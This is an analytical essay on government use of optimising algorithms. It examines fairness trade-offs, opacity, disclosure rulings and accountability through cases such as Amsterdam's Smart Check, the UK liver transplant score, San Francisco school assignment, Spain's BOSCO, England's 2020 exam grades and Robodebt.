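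Wilms and Heitz prove that the best trade-offs between the decision-maker's goal and a single measure of group fairness always set a threshold for each group, and that sometimes the best rule selects the people below the threshold. In a simulation with the values above, they measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' average welfare. Along most of the trade-off frontier, members of one group got the treatment only if their chance of being ill was below a certain level, so those most likely to benefit went without. This narrows the gap by making the better-off group worse off. A planner who cared about the worse-off group's welfare, and not about the gap itself, would have no reason to do this.

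Whether the aim is to help the worse-off group or to close the gap between groups can also change how much utility a decision-maker gives up. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) uses German credit data to model a lender who decides on loans and a social planner who judges the effects on borrowers. With a separate rule for each group, the lender could keep about 98 per cent of its maximum utility if the planner wanted the best result for the worse-off group, but less than 75 per cent if the planner wanted no gap. Policies that did best on accuracy and equal error rates for creditworthy borrowers often did poorly when the researchers measured everyone's welfare. Gupta and colleagues think the usual criteria cover only part of what matters, not that they are flawed.

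Someone has to supply the welfare numbers. A city that used this approach for fraud checks would have to put a number on how much an investigator's visit harms an innocent applicant, and people could easily dispute that number.

### Looking beyond the algorithm

Green thinks the conflict between fairness criteria seems so troubling because researchers look only at the moment of decision. Past and present discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that raise the risk of crime. Even a perfect risk tool would therefore lead courts to jail Black defendants before trial at a higher rate. Those decisions would look fair while punishing people for circumstances that injustice created.

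The mathematical result still holds, but Green offers two ways out of the dilemma it creates. Governments can reduce the disparities that exist between groups before a decision is made, and if base rates become equal, the criteria no longer conflict. They can also reduce the harm that follows from a bad score, so that the choice of criterion matters less. Equalising base rates may take generations, and judges have to decide cases now, but reducing the harm can work much faster. Paying for rides to court is a modest example, since it helps people who might miss a hearing instead of jailing them.

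The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness belongs to a whole system of people, rules and institutions, so it is a mistake to look for it in an algorithm's statistics. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Testing the scores alone would not have revealed this.

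Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have jailed people for crimes they might commit. Companies advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits, but there is little good evidence that it can predict who will do a job well. One video tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists added a bookshelf to the background. Software that rejected applicants at random would meet statistical parity and equal error rates, so passing these tests does not prove that a system deserves to be used.

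Fairness tests are still useful. Narayanan lists cases in which evidence of bias led to changes: Amazon scrapped a program that marked down women's CVs, and British police altered a tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated diabetes most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably because they have less access to doctors. Comparing the model's predictions with blood tests exposed the error. Kasy criticises fairness criteria but accepts that bias is one of the causes of inequality, so anyone who wants to reduce inequality has a reason to look for bias.

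The theoretical case against the tests also assumes perfect prediction, which no government has. In practice, a failed test is often a sign that something has gone wrong and needs an explanation, while a pass deserves much less weight. Narayanan sees the criteria as diagnostics that nobody should treat as constraints to satisfy. European law makes a similar distinction. Deman (2026) concludes that the European Union's AI Act regulates algorithmic bias, while existing non-discrimination law still determines whether discrimination has occurred.

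### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Few governments have tried harder than the city of Amsterdam to pass a fairness test. Dutch officials had reason to worry, because the national government had resigned in 2021 over wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. Rotterdam officials had never run code to check whether their welfare fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

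Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers decided which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. More than half of investigations found no wrongdoing, and Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, conceded that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of investigations, avoid bias, and do better than its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

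The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and the city gave journalists the code.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, calculated how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

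| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants in the second row and against non-Dutch applicants in the others. These results conflict because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 47 per cent of Dutch applications and 60 per cent of non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Those rates are doubtful because they depend on the judgement of city staff, and the city admitted that its labels were subjective.

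Amsterdam chose to equalise the third row to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. This is a reasonable aim, but it does not protect blameless individuals equally. If the city had brought both groups to 15 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 37 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 28 per cent for a Dutch one.

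The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, and they also wrongly flagged women more often. To correct the model, the developers changed the weight of past cases in its training. Among applicants with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to those who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and they did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. The gap on the city's chosen measure almost vanished, but the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents.

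From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, but these were hardly any more likely to find a problem. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the project. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use since September 2023.

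### Which objections a better model would have met

Much of this was plainly defective. The model was meant to reduce investigations but increased them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but everyone involved would have liked to fix it.

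The city's Participation Council had objected before any of these results came in. Its 15 members include welfare recipients and their advocates. Officials presented the plan to them in autumn 2021 and made some changes they asked for, such as dropping age from the model. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment, writing that it "affects the fundamental rights of citizens". The council said that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was "disproportionate".

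A more accurate model would have addressed part of this. With 30 frauds in 1,000 applications, a model that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other applicants would still send investigators to about 49 innocent people, twice as many as the frauds it caught. With perfect predictions, that number would fall to zero. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, could then have told the council that rejecting the model would lead to more innocent people being investigated, because caseworkers would keep making mistakes.

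This would be a strong reply, but the council could accept it and still object to scoring everyone who asks for help in order to find a few cheats. It could also object that, even when the model correctly flags a mistake on a form, a person who made it innocently may face the same demands for bank records as a fraudster. None of the city's aims covered eligible people who might be too afraid of an investigation to apply.

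Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their cases, worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" when errors needed correcting. An accurate model would make fewer errors, but the people it misjudged would still need someone to listen to them, and might find it harder to persuade officials who had learned to trust the model. A right of appeal would help, but people may still object to the model. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the prospect of an appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

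De Koning doubted that the whole council would have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The doubt seems justified, but the explanation is unfair to the council. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said that its members had wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them. The city's fairness measure could show only whether wrongful investigations would fall evenly on different groups.

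## How opacity weakens democratic challenge

Amsterdam's Participation Council could oppose Smart Check because officials showed it the plan more than a year before the live trial. People affected by an optimiser often know far less. A decision is opaque when the people it affects cannot learn how officials reached it or what standard they used. This is separate from whether the decision was good, since a government can disclose or conceal good and bad plans alike.

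### What can stay hidden

Suppose a ministry uses a program to choose clinic sites that minimise the average journey, and the village of Dean loses out. Its residents get a letter announcing clinics at Ashby and Colne. If the letter does not mention the program, they may suspect that someone favours Ashby and waste their effort on the wrong complaint. If they know about the program but not its objective, they cannot argue for minimising the longest journey instead. If they know the objective but not the other plans, they cannot tell that putting the clinics at Burton and Dean would have brought everyone within twenty minutes of one but doubled the average journey.

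Governments can leave people in the dark about at least six things:

| What people cannot learn | The challenge they lose | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| That officials used an optimiser | Asking what its goal was | Secrecy, or nobody thought to mention it |
| The objective | Arguing that the goal is wrong | Secrecy, or lack of expertise if the formula is public but hard to read |
| The weights | Arguing that the right goals have the wrong priorities | Secrecy, or lack of expertise |
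| The predictive model | Showing that its forecasts are wrong for some people | Complexity, sometimes secrecy |
| The rejected options | Showing that a better plan was available | Secrecy, or complexity if there are too many to list |
| The reason for one person's result | Appealing against it | Complexity, because the result often depends on everyone else |

Opacity can come from secrecy, where someone has the information and withholds it; from complexity, where even an expert with full access would struggle to follow the reasoning; or from lack of expertise, where an expert could follow it but the people affected cannot. Jenna Burrell drew much the same distinction for machine learning in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A court can order a ministry to publish a secret, but it cannot make a survival model simple or train every patient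 in statistics.

Officials can lack expertise too. A researcher who studied the redesign of America's kidney allocation system told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that policymakers "lack expertise and confidence to ask key questions about algorithms". Some choices never reach officials, who then know no more about them than the public does. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, warns that programmers who have to turn an imprecise policy into code may settle the unclear parts themselves.

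Complexity is usually a poor reason to hide an objective. Nobody could follow every step by which a computer picks 315 of Germany's hospitals to treat children, but its objective, the lowest total travel time, is easy to understand. Anyone with the driving times could also propose a rival plan and calculate its total. Objectives are much harder to understand when they contain a prediction, as the British liver score does.

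### One patient's search for her score

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions including cystic fibrosis, needed a liver transplant. She discovered only by accident that a score would decide whether she was offered one. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of the score and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a Financial Times investigation.

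Eventually she found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. It works out the score from details about a patient, and it showed her how strongly the score favoured older people.

Public information about the scheme listed its inputs at length, including age. But a list of inputs does not show whether being older raises or lowers the score, or by how much. A calculator for the score lets anyone find out by changing the age and keeping the other inputs the same. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the inscrutability of algorithms is a myth, because a patient can learn how a system treats one case without understanding how it works internally.

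That is largely right about how the score behaves, but Meredith could not learn from the calculator why young patients did badly. The main reason was that the objective counts only the next five years of life. Someone who had seen only inputs and scores might reasonably have asked the agency to stop using age, but that would have left the five-year limit in place. A score also does not show a patient's place in the queue, which depends on the donor and on who else is waiting.

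Calculators can also expose defects that a published formula does not. The scheme used ordinary statistical models, with coefficients that an expert could read. But it had separate models for patients with and without cancer, so no single coefficient looked wrong. To find the error that penalised cancer patients, someone had to enter the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) reported the error in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, five years after the scheme began, and noted in passing that the score mostly measured need. They published their findings as a letter in a medical journal, which Narayanan and colleagues liken to the discussion pages behind a Wikipedia article, and most patients would not know to look there.

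### The argument from opacity

Cases like Meredith's suggest a general argument:

1. Citizens must be able to challenge public policy.
2. To challenge a policy, they need to know what choice officials made and what the alternatives were.
3. A hidden objective keeps both from them.
4. So governments should not optimise public policy for hidden objectives.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that a good purpose does not justify power by itself. This answers a defender of the liver scheme who might say that patients need a good score more than they need a debate about it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, Lazar thinks that those who hold power must also have proper authority and follow legitimate procedures, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine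 that they do. Lazar calls this a publicity requirement, and officials can meet it only if they can explain their decisions, including the computer tools behind them. On this view, an agency that happened to choose the ideal objective but could not explain it would still be doing something wrong.

Lazar's standard depends on what "reasonably competent" means. He does not require every patient to be able to follow a survival model, so it might be enough for some outsiders to check the model and tell everyone else what they find. The liver scheme arguably meets that standard, since its formula was public and outside doctors found the flaws. But finding them took five years, and Meredith could do little until one of those doctors built a calculator.

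In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects to this kind of dependence. Pamuk argues that people still rely on experts and officials under two measures meant to empower them: publishing how a system works, and giving counterfactual explanations, which state how a result would have differed if the facts had been different. Pamuk proposes explanations aimed at public scrutiny instead. Meredith, for example, might have been told that she would have ranked higher at 65. This is useless as advice to a patient but very useful as evidence about a policy, and results like it helped to start a national argument.

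John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is more pessimistic about rule by algorithm, which it calls "algocracy". Danaher separates the concern that governments collect and use data without people's knowledge from the concern that people could not follow an algorithm's reasoning even if governments hid nothing. Rule by algorithm could then resemble rule by an expert elite, with citizens having to accept decisions they cannot assess, though those decisions might be better than everyone else's. Danaher doubts that people can easily resist such systems or adapt to them.

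The comparison fits a rule learned from data better than an objective that someone wrote by hand. Danaher's worry applies to the Boston program's search for a timetable, which few parents could have followed. But the parents' complaint was about the program's goal, which treated a 1:55 finish as no worse than one at 3:55, and any parent could have objected to that.

Boston also shows that the second premise is too strong. Parents defeated the timetable without knowing much about its objective, because they only needed to know when their own children would come home. But few of them understood that later high-school starts depended on earlier elementary ones, so they could reject the plan much more easily than they could suggest a better one. The city went back to a timetable that hardly anyone had defended. People who can see only the outcome can still reject a policy, but they generally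 need to know the objective and the alternatives to say what officials should do instead.

Boston's parents also learned the new school start times together, so they could compare them. A patient who gets no liver sees only their own case, while the pattern shows up only in the records of hundreds of patients. Hiding a system's objective therefore does the most harm when people lose out one at a time.

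Researchers can sometimes infer a policy's welfare weights from its outcomes, so hiding the objective does not always conceal the choice that was made. They did this for Mexico's cash payments, though it took data from a large experiment. Publishing the objective, in turn, does not necessarily reveal the alternatives. A Boston parent who had read the whole formula would still not have known what a less disruptive timetable would have cost.

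### San Francisco's "lottery"

San Francisco's system for assigning children to schools shows that secrecy is not the only problem. The district adopted it in 2011 with transparency as one of its three main goals, and economists had published the method and proved theorems about it. The system still left parents confused and angry, and Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) studied why in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*.

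Families rank as many schools as they like. Elementary schools give priority to siblings of current pupils, then to children from the neighbourhoods whose schools have the lowest test scores. The program aims to satisfy families' preferences as efficiently as possible, and uses a variant of a method called top trading cycles. In the basic form of this method, the program links each child to their favourite school that still has a place, and each school to the child with the highest priority there. Wherever the links form a loop, each child in the loop gets the school they are linked to. The program then removes those children and places and repeats the process with the rest.

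Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara apply to three schools with one place each. Ana has the highest priority at North School but prefers South. Ben has the highest priority at South but prefers North. Cara also wants North, and has higher priority there than Ben. The links run from Ana to South to Ben to North and back to Ana, so Ana gets South, Ben gets North, and Cara goes to the third school.

Cara's parents could fairly ask why Ben got into North with a lower priority than Cara. Ana could have had that place, but she swapped it for one Ben could have had at South. If the district had banned the swap, Ana would have gone to North and Ben to South, and Cara would still have missed out. This is a good explanation, but it isn't obvious, and Cara's parents can check it only by learning what two other families wanted.

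Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents, analysed 128 online posts and comments, and examined the 2017 kindergarten applications of 4,594 children. None of the 13 felt they clearly understood the algorithm, although every household that gave its details included someone with a degree. Many parents thought it was mostly or entirely random, and one said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." In fact, chance only breaks ties between children with the same priority.

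These misunderstandings could do harm. The method is strategy-proof, meaning a family cannot get a better result by misstating its preferences. But some parents advised others to list only two schools to improve their chances. In the example, a shorter list would not have got Cara into North and could have left her with no school her parents had chosen.

Families from the priority neighbourhoods ranked 5.5 schools on average, other families ranked 11.6, and white families ranked 16.5. Robertson and colleagues suspect that better-off families strategise more, but they accept that parents in the priority neighbourhoods had less reason to make long lists, because 96 per cent of children there got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent elsewhere. The interviews included few low-income families and no Black parents among those who gave their ethnicity, so they provide little evidence about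 many of the people the district most wanted to help.

The larger problem was the algorithm's objective, which was to satisfy families' preferences. Those preferences were already divided by race and income, so satisfying them produced divided schools. The district's first goal was to reverse racial isolation, but in December 2018 its board found that segregation had increased since 2011 and voted to replace the system. This was a defect judged by the district's own goals, though a parent who valued choice above integration could have seen nothing wrong with the same results.

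Like Boston's parents, the board could see the outcome without understanding the algorithm. But the best-looking figure, the 96 per cent who got their first choice, did not reveal the problem. Those children still went to schools where 45 per cent of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57 per cent at other children's schools. Robertson and colleagues found that the most important information for parents was which available schools would best meet their needs. The most relevant fact about the algorithm itself was their chance of getting each school. The district should publish all of this, but it mainly helps families fill in a form. Voters deciding whether family preferences should be the objective need to know how the schools would change under a different objective.

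### What courts have ordered governments to disclose

Courts have dealt mainly with secrecy. The leading recent case concerns BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount in Spain. An energy company enters an applicant's details, and the program returns a yes, a no, or a notice that it could not complete the check, but a rejected applicant gets no reasons.

All existing recipients had to apply again by the end of 2018. About 1.5 million households then got the discount, down from 2.4 million under the old scheme, although an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code in the Spanish Court* (2026) by the FSFE, a free-software campaign group. Rejected applicants contacted Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, and in 2018 Civio asked the government for the source code.

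Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results in 2019, but not to the code. Two courts then sided with the government, accepting that the code was intellectual property and that publishing it would help hackers reach sensitive personal data. An official had also warned that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Spain's supreme court overturned those decisions on 11 September 2025. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the judges decided that a description of what the program does was not enough, because nobody could use it to check that the code followed the law. The lack of reasons made appeals harder, and any mistake in the code would be repeated across many applications. The judges decided that general warnings about security could not outweigh these problems, and that outside scrutiny might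 even make the program safer. They also gave less protection to state-owned intellectual property with no commercial use, as Civio (2025) explains. But in its report on 2025, Civio complained that the government had still not handed over the code by the end of the year.

BOSCO applies fixed rules and does not optimise anything, so the case is of limited help to people like the residents of Dean. The textbook chapter on automated decisions distinguishes between applying a rule inconsistently and applying it consistently without a good reason for it. Source code helps with the first kind of arbitrariness. Spanish law sets out who should get the discount, so Civio can check the code against it for defects. A law that requires a health ministry to site clinics "equitably" gives Dean's residents no such definite standard to check the code against. Reading the code would show that the program minimised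 the average journey, but not why the ministry wanted that or which other plans it considered.

The Spanish judges connected access to information with public participation in decisions, and that reasoning could extend to objectives. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that public algorithms should meet the same standards of openness as regulations, because both settle decisions in advance. The argument seems even stronger for optimisers than for BOSCO, because BOSCO's rules were already in a public regulation, whereas a ministry that chooses average travel time as its objective may have recorded that choice only in the program.

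Italy's courts have dealt with a case closer to optimisation. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used a program to assign teachers to posts around the country according to their rankings and preferences. Some had to move to distant provinces even though places they had asked for had vacancies. In 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code. In April 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that being unable to understand how the program had assigned the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure. It required openness about who made an algorithm, how it reaches decisions, which data count, and what priorities it applies. In December 2019 the same court added that a decision should not rest on an algorithm alone, and that algorithms must not discriminate. The requirement to reveal priorities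 comes closest to giving people a right to know an optimiser's weights.

Other countries are less consistent about releasing source code. The FSFE notes that French law has treated source code as a government document since 2016, though French courts have sometimes blocked its release. A Dutch ruling kept the code of a parliamentary app secret, but that app only streams debates, so the comparison is weak.

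European data protection law also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, which Spain's Tribunal Supremo distinguished from a right to source code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes a shift in campaigns for openness, from demanding code and data towards demanding accountability and explanations. The Tribunal Supremo, by contrast, found an explanation insufficient. The court was right in Civio's case, because Civio wanted to catch errors, but a clear account of the objective and the alternatives would usually be more useful than the code to someone who disputes a government's goal.

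### What a public register leaves out

Governments could spare people these lawsuits by publishing information before anyone asks. Several now keep public registers of the algorithms they use. The British register includes NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, an entry from June 2025 that covers the liver score and the schemes for other organs.

The entry gives the job title of the official responsible, the type of database and the risks the agency has identified. It describes the aims as effective use of organs, safety, survival and equity. It does not state what the liver program maximises, what weight each aim gets, or that the score does not count survival beyond five years. It links to policy documents and research papers for such details. It dates the liver model to March 2018, although the agency put new estimates into the score in October 2022.

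A single entry cannot show how well registers work in general, but part of the problem is the standard form. It has headings for a supplier's company number and for data cleaning, but none for the objective or the weights. An agency could therefore complete the form without revealing either. One sentence could have stated the liver score's objective, including the five-year limit.

Under the form's heading for alternatives, the agency explains that it simulated many versions of each scheme, partly to help set the weights, and that a working group including patients chose between them. But the agency does not describe the rejected versions, and adds that "no other scheme is considered" because the evidence pointed to the present one. Patients who want to argue for a ten-year limit cannot learn from the entry whether the group tried one, or who would have gained.

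The entry is more encouraging about appeals than Meredith's experience is. Patients can challenge the information behind their ranking and ask a person to review it, and the agency promises to explain why it accepts or rejects each challenge.

Civio is campaigning for a compulsory national register in Spain and has built a simulator of a scoring table that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 to help decide on temporary leave. Like Harrison's calculator, the simulator lets people see how the scoring works in a particular case, which a register entry cannot do.

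### Objections to openness

Human decisions can be more opaque than a program. Before the allocation schemes, each transplant centre chose its own patients, which NHS Blood and Transplant says was neither equitable nor transparent. According to a BMJ blog post, algorithms are useful partly because they force people to state their values and decide how much each should count. For example, critics of the liver score could attack its five-year limit because it was written down. If dozens of surgeons had each quietly favoured older patients, critics would have had no rule to point to.

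This is a good reason to prefer a written objective to unwritten discretion, but it does not justify hiding the objective. The textbook chapter also questions the comparison with individual human judgement, because public bodies already make most important decisions through formal procedures. These bodies have to give reasons because the people inside them can be biased and hard to read.

Officials also worry that disclosure will help people game the system, and sometimes they are right. A fraudster who knew which answers raised a Smart Check score could avoid giving them. But knowing that Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations and an even spread of wrongful ones would not help the fraudster. The risk of gaming can justify hiding parts of a predictive model, at least for a while, but it seldom justifies hiding the objective.

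The exception is an objective that depends on what people say they want. In Boston's survey, a parent who knew how a program would use the ratings could have given one start time the highest rating and all the others the lowest. San Francisco's method removes the reward for this kind of exaggeration, but parents still tried to game it because they didn't understand or trust it. Better explanations might have reduced the gaming there.

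Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller argue in *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges* (2020) that political compromise often relies on vagueness, because people with different priorities can support the same broad goal and each read it in their own way. An optimiser needs an explicit objective, and writing one can end the agreement. In Boston, almost anyone could support an "equitable" timetable, but that agreement broke down when the district had to produce one.

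Delay can lead to deaths. Narayanan and colleagues note that the public process behind America's kidney allocation system took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place. But an optimiser needs a precise goal. If politicians agree only on "equity", somebody still has to turn it into a number, and the politicians' agreement lasts only while they ignore that number. Narayanan and colleagues observe that a veneer of data-driven decision making helps committees reach consensus even though it hides many value judgements. A vague agreement of this sort does not leave the question open for later bargaining, because one answer is already built into the program.

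Governments can keep some of the benefits of vagueness by having politicians vote on plans instead of weights. One councillor might support clinics at Burton and Dean because nobody should have to travel for half an hour, and another because Dean's road floods in winter. They can vote for the same plan without agreeing on how much a minute of travel matters. But they still need to see what the other plans offer, so officials should publish the main rejected options even if nobody can agree on an objective.

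## Who answers for an optimised policy

Publishing an objective and the rejected options lets people see what a government chose, but does not oblige anyone to defend the choice. Accountability does, because it means answering to others who can impose consequences, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. Political scientist Mark Bovens calls them a forum in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007).

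Several people contribute to an optimised policy, and each owes a different explanation:

| | What they have to explain | To whom | By what standard | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Why this goal, and why these losers | Parliament and voters | Whether the goal is just and lawful | Dismissal, defeat at an election |
| Agency | How it turned the goal into a formula | The minister, parliament, the courts | Its legal duties | The minister overrules it, or its head resigns |
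| Analyst | How accurate the model is, and which choices drive the result | The agency and other experts | Professional standards | Loss of reputation or job |
| Supplier | Whether the program does what the agency ordered | The agency | The contract | Penalties, loss of the contract |
| Official who carries out the result | Whether they applied it correctly | Managers and appeal bodies | The rules | Discipline, or an appeal body overturns the decision |

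The people of Dean get no clinic under the plan with the lowest average journey. If they questioned each party in this table, starting from the bottom, they would find that the local official followed the plan, the supplier's program does find the lowest average, the analyst's travel times are right, and the agency's formula matches the minister's request. Each of these four can justify their own part, but only the minister can say why the average should count for more than the longest journey.

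*When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that software tends to disperse accountability, because no one seems to have made the decision. An optimiser should make accountability clearer in one respect, because someone had to write down its objective. But when a minister sets the aim and an agency writes the formula, each can blame the other, as happened in England in 2020.

### England's exam grades

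In March 2020 the British government closed schools to most pupils because of Covid-19 and cancelled that summer's exams in England. These included A levels, taken at about 18, which decide most university places, and GCSEs, taken at about 16. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, wrote to Ofqual, the independent exams regulator. His letter, *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act* (Williamson, 2020), asked for grades based on schools' judgements of their pupils and adjusted to a common standard. Ofqual was to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

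There were good reasons for this aim. If grades rose sharply, employers might trust the whole year's results less, or favour that year's pupils over equally able ones from other years. Schools also differed in how generously they graded. *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on Behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025) reports that some schools that normally had a full spread of results predicted only A* and A grades, the two highest. Jonathan Slater, then the department's most senior civil servant, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that officials had strong evidence that teachers' assessments were likely to be biased against disadvantaged pupils. In Ofqual's public consultation, 89 per cent of respondents agreed with the aims of standardising grades, though only 45 per cent of teachers' unions and representative groups did.

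For each subject, schools sent in an expected grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. As Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains, the model then predicted each school's spread of grades from its past results, adjusted for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. It assigned those grades to pupils in rank order.

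Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for biology, and its adjusted record predicts one A*, three As, six Bs, six Cs, three Ds and an E. The top-ranked pupil gets the A*, the next three get As, and the pupil ranked twentieth gets the E, even if the teachers expected a C. If the record predicts no A*, even the top-ranked pupil cannot get one. The teachers' grades counted only in small groups, where there were too few past results to be reliable.

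The program only applied a formula. Ofqual had searched for a model earlier, by testing a range of them on data from previous years. It chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex. It also considered how easily exam boards could run each model and schools could understand it.

### How far the model met its aim

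Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Tes (2020), a magazine for teachers, reported that the model had lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades and raised 2.26 per cent. A and A* grades made up 27.6 per cent of the final results, compared with 37.7 per cent of the teachers' grades and about 25.2 per cent of results in 2019. The model therefore removed roughly four fifths of the increase in top grades between the 2019 results and the teachers' grades. Much of the remaining increase came from small groups, where teachers' optimistic grades largely stood. This helped independent schools, which tend to have smaller classes.

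By the minister's measure, the model came close to its goal, but its results for individuals were much worse. Slater had expected it to lower many grades by one and a few by two, and was very concerned that some had fallen by three or four. *Exam Results 2020*, an internal government note by the deputy cabinet secretary (MacNamara, 2020), includes an exam board's report of a student with a D in maths and an A in further maths, the harder subject. At the end of July, Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment had warned officials that the model would disadvantage between 400 and 4,000 high-performing students.

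Ofqual's own tests found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade of the true grade. An error of one grade can still lose a pupil a university place. The claim that the model singled out poor pupils has less support. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports reductions of similar size across social groups, with better-off pupils losing more at the top grades and poorer pupils losing more at lower grades.

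The D in maths looks like a defect that everyone involved would have wanted to fix, but most of the 39.1 per cent of grades that were lowered followed from the aim of keeping the distribution steady. Teachers had generally predicted what each pupil would get on a good day, so they gave far more top grades than pupils had achieved in any recent year. Even a model that predicted every pupil's exam result perfectly would have had to lower many of the teachers' grades. It would have lowered the right ones, but the pupils affected would have had no exam paper to show where they had gone wrong.

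Slater had told Williamson beforehand that these pupils would be very disappointed. He recalls that Williamson acknowledged this but "felt it was a price worth paying". Tes reported that Susan Acland-Hood, who succeeded Slater, told the inquiry she did not think the public would have accepted any attempt to standardise grades.

### Why appeals could not help

Williamson's direction in March limited appeals to whether the process "used the right data and was correctly applied". Many appeal systems work this way, because they exist to correct mistakes. Suppose the biology pupil who came twentieth appeals against the E. The school sent the right ranking, its past results are accurate, and the exam board calculated the grade correctly. The appeal fails because the pupil is objecting to the rule itself, which gives somebody an E however much they know.

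An agency can welcome a successful appeal against a mistake, because correcting the mistake usually brings the system closer to its goal, but upholding a complaint about the goal itself moves the system away from that goal. If every pupil who lost a grade could have got it back on appeal, the share of top grades would have returned to about 38 per cent, and the minister's aim would have failed. Where supply is fixed, as with donated livers, upholding such a complaint also moves down the list other people who take no part in the appeal.

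Individual appeals against Australia's Robodebt scheme helped the people who won them but did not stop the government from using a faulty method. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid benefits by averaging people's annual income from tax records over every fortnight of the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe money. The law required the government to use what people actually earned in each fortnight. Tribunal members told the department in individual cases that its method could not prove a debt, and those claimants won. The department kept using the method on everyone else until late 2019, when it conceded a test case in court. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

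A Robodebt victim with old payslips could show that the debt was false, but someone complaining about a system's objective has no comparable document to prove their case. The textbook chapter on automated decisions gives a smaller example of a correct record that leads to an absurd result. In a system that assessed how much care people needed, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

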